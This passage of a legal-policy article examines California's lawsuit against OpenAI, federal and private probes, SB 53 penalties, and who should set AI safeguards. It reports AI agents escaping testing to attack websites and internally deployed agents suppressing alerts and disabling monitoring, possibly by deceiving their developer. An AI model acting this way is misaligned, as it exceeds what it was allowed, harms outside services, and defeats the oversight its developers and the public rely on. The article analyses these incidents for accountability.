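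The older laws have some advantages for the state. Under SB 53, the state would have to connect each failure to the Frontier Governance Framework or another duty in the Act, and show that the model exceeded the computing threshold. A deception claim under the older laws can rest on any public statement by OpenAI. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to run the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. If a court accepts that argument, keeping the fuller promises in a separate document won't protect a company that misleads people about them.

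The state is also seeking broader remedies. It wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger to the public, repay money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the conduct. Such an order could specify which safeguards must be running before a test begins, and a judge could enforce it. That would be stricter than anything in SB 53.

Each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, faces a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum for both defendants combined would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement. With a million such people, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant, though a judge could set a much lower amount.

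#### How strong the case is

The state's objection to removing safeguards is the least convincing part of its argument. OpenAI has said openly that it switched them off in July, and some of them have to be off during a hacking test. The allegation about OpenAI's assurances is stronger. OpenAI admitted in August that its monitoring had not covered all the training and test runs in which models used tools. If it had told the public before July that it constantly monitored these experiments, the state needs only to compare that statement with the admission.

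The public nuisance claim is harder to assess because a public nuisance interferes with rights that a community or a considerable number of people share, and most of the known damage in July fell on OpenAI and one other company. Bonta anticipates this objection, arguing that any internet-connected service could be at risk next time. The court will have to decide whether that possibility, together with OpenAI's other incidents, is enough to establish a public nuisance.

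OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Pusateri pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

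Other companies have had similar incidents, as Pusateri says and as Anthropic's disclosures in July showed. But that is a better reason to investigate Anthropic than to leave OpenAI alone. The improvements since July may persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary, but they have little bearing on whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true.

Boone also notes that, according to Bonta, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is closer to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident than the July attack was, because it concerns internal deployment. If an agent did this by deceiving OpenAI and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, OpenAI had to tell the state within 15 days of discovering it.

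#### The dispute over the subpoena

Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and sued 47 days later. The state says the company responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described some of the incidents in general terms. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) presents this alleged obstruction as a central part of the case.

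Outsiders have only the state's description of what OpenAI handed over. Seven weeks is not long to search the records of tens of thousands of agents, and some of those records could help an attacker. But OpenAI had been investigating the July attack for more than two months when the subpoena arrived, so it should have been able to produce a dated list of incidents.

If the case continues, the state can demand documents and question staff under oath, which could establish what the on-call team knew on 27 June and when OpenAI first linked its models to the attack. OpenAI said in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's alert logs and messages should show which description is more accurate. But a settlement, or a court order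 protecting confidential material, could keep them from the public.

### Federal and private cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is also investigating. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

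Like Bonta, the FTC is relying on a general law against unfair and deceptive practices. It has no federal rule to enforce on when a safeguard must be in place, but it can compare what a company told customers with what the company did. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. More often, it obtains an order that binds the company for many years, then seeks penalties if the company breaches it. Such an order could require regular outside assessments, as the FTC's privacy orders often have. By early December, the FTC had not announced any finding against either company.

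Private groups can't sue under SB 53, but they can try to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. On 12 November, four nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Unlike the Attorney General, they must first show that they lost money or property because of the defendants' conduct. If they can show this, they could request internal records from all five developers, including some that have published very little about their training safeguards.

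### Whether a $1 million ceiling deters

Gallagher argues that SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million does little to deter companies as large as OpenAI, which was worth $730 billion, and Anthropic, whose revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would have earned $1 million in about 26 minutes. A fine of 3% of that revenue, the European maximum, would be $600 million.

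OpenAI's new monitoring takes a lot of computing power, and a two-week pause in training a frontier model delays everything that depends on it. Either must cost far more than the $1 million fine, so a company that cared only about money would pay the fine rather than comply.

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, but the total could be higher because the law has no rule for counting violations. If a company used a model internally for 30 days without a promised safeguard, a court might find one violation or 30. A false statement about compliance would be a further violation, bringing the maximum in this example to $31 million. That would still be a small expense for OpenAI.

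Yet the companies act as if their legal exposure matters. Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework just before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI wrote one a few months later. An official finding that a company broke its own safety rules could also damage its reputation, help other plaintiffs and worry investors. These consequences may well matter more than the fine. Unfortunately, a company can avoid them by promising less as well as by keeping its promises, and a higher penalty would strengthen both incentives.

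The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the penalty. If an Attorney General discovers one in ten late safeguards, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000. Because SB 53 doesn't require companies to report when their safeguards started working, the state will often learn that one was late only if an employee reports it or an accident reveals it.

### Whether the law should set the safeguards

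Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, has defended lawmakers' reluctance to prescribe safeguards in SB 53. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so people who understand it should take the lead.

The events of 2026 partly support his argument. A legislator writing detailed rules in 2025 would probably have focused on filters and refusals in public products. Few would have thought to require monitoring of agents that leave each other messages on an internal service during a hacking test. OpenAI's requirements after the attack came from engineers who had studied what went wrong, and the requirements changed again within weeks when another agent escaped.

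SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, one of its few technical rules, becomes less useful as developers learn to build stronger models with less computing power. The Act would not cover a dangerous model just below the threshold. Legislators anticipated this and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

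Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but argues that the companies bound by them shouldn't either. She points to American accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts sets the rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the required outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so at least one senior figure in the industry has been willing to consider rules that the companies don't control. The private bodies might attract customers by being lenient, which the government would have to prevent through its licences.

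Congress could make much of this debate moot by overriding state AI laws, as the White House recommended in March 2026. The recommendation did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Ball's argument is about the safeguards themselves and is much weaker against rules on record-keeping. Legislators can require a company to log when it switched each monitor on, when staff first used a model and when a training run continued, even if they don't know which monitor works best. SB 53 already makes companies keep the unredacted versions of their published reports for five years. Legislators could extend that duty to these logs and require companies to give the three dates in a confidential filing for each major model. Engineers would still be free to choose the safeguards, and the Attorney General could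 check the order of events without waiting for an attack on another company.
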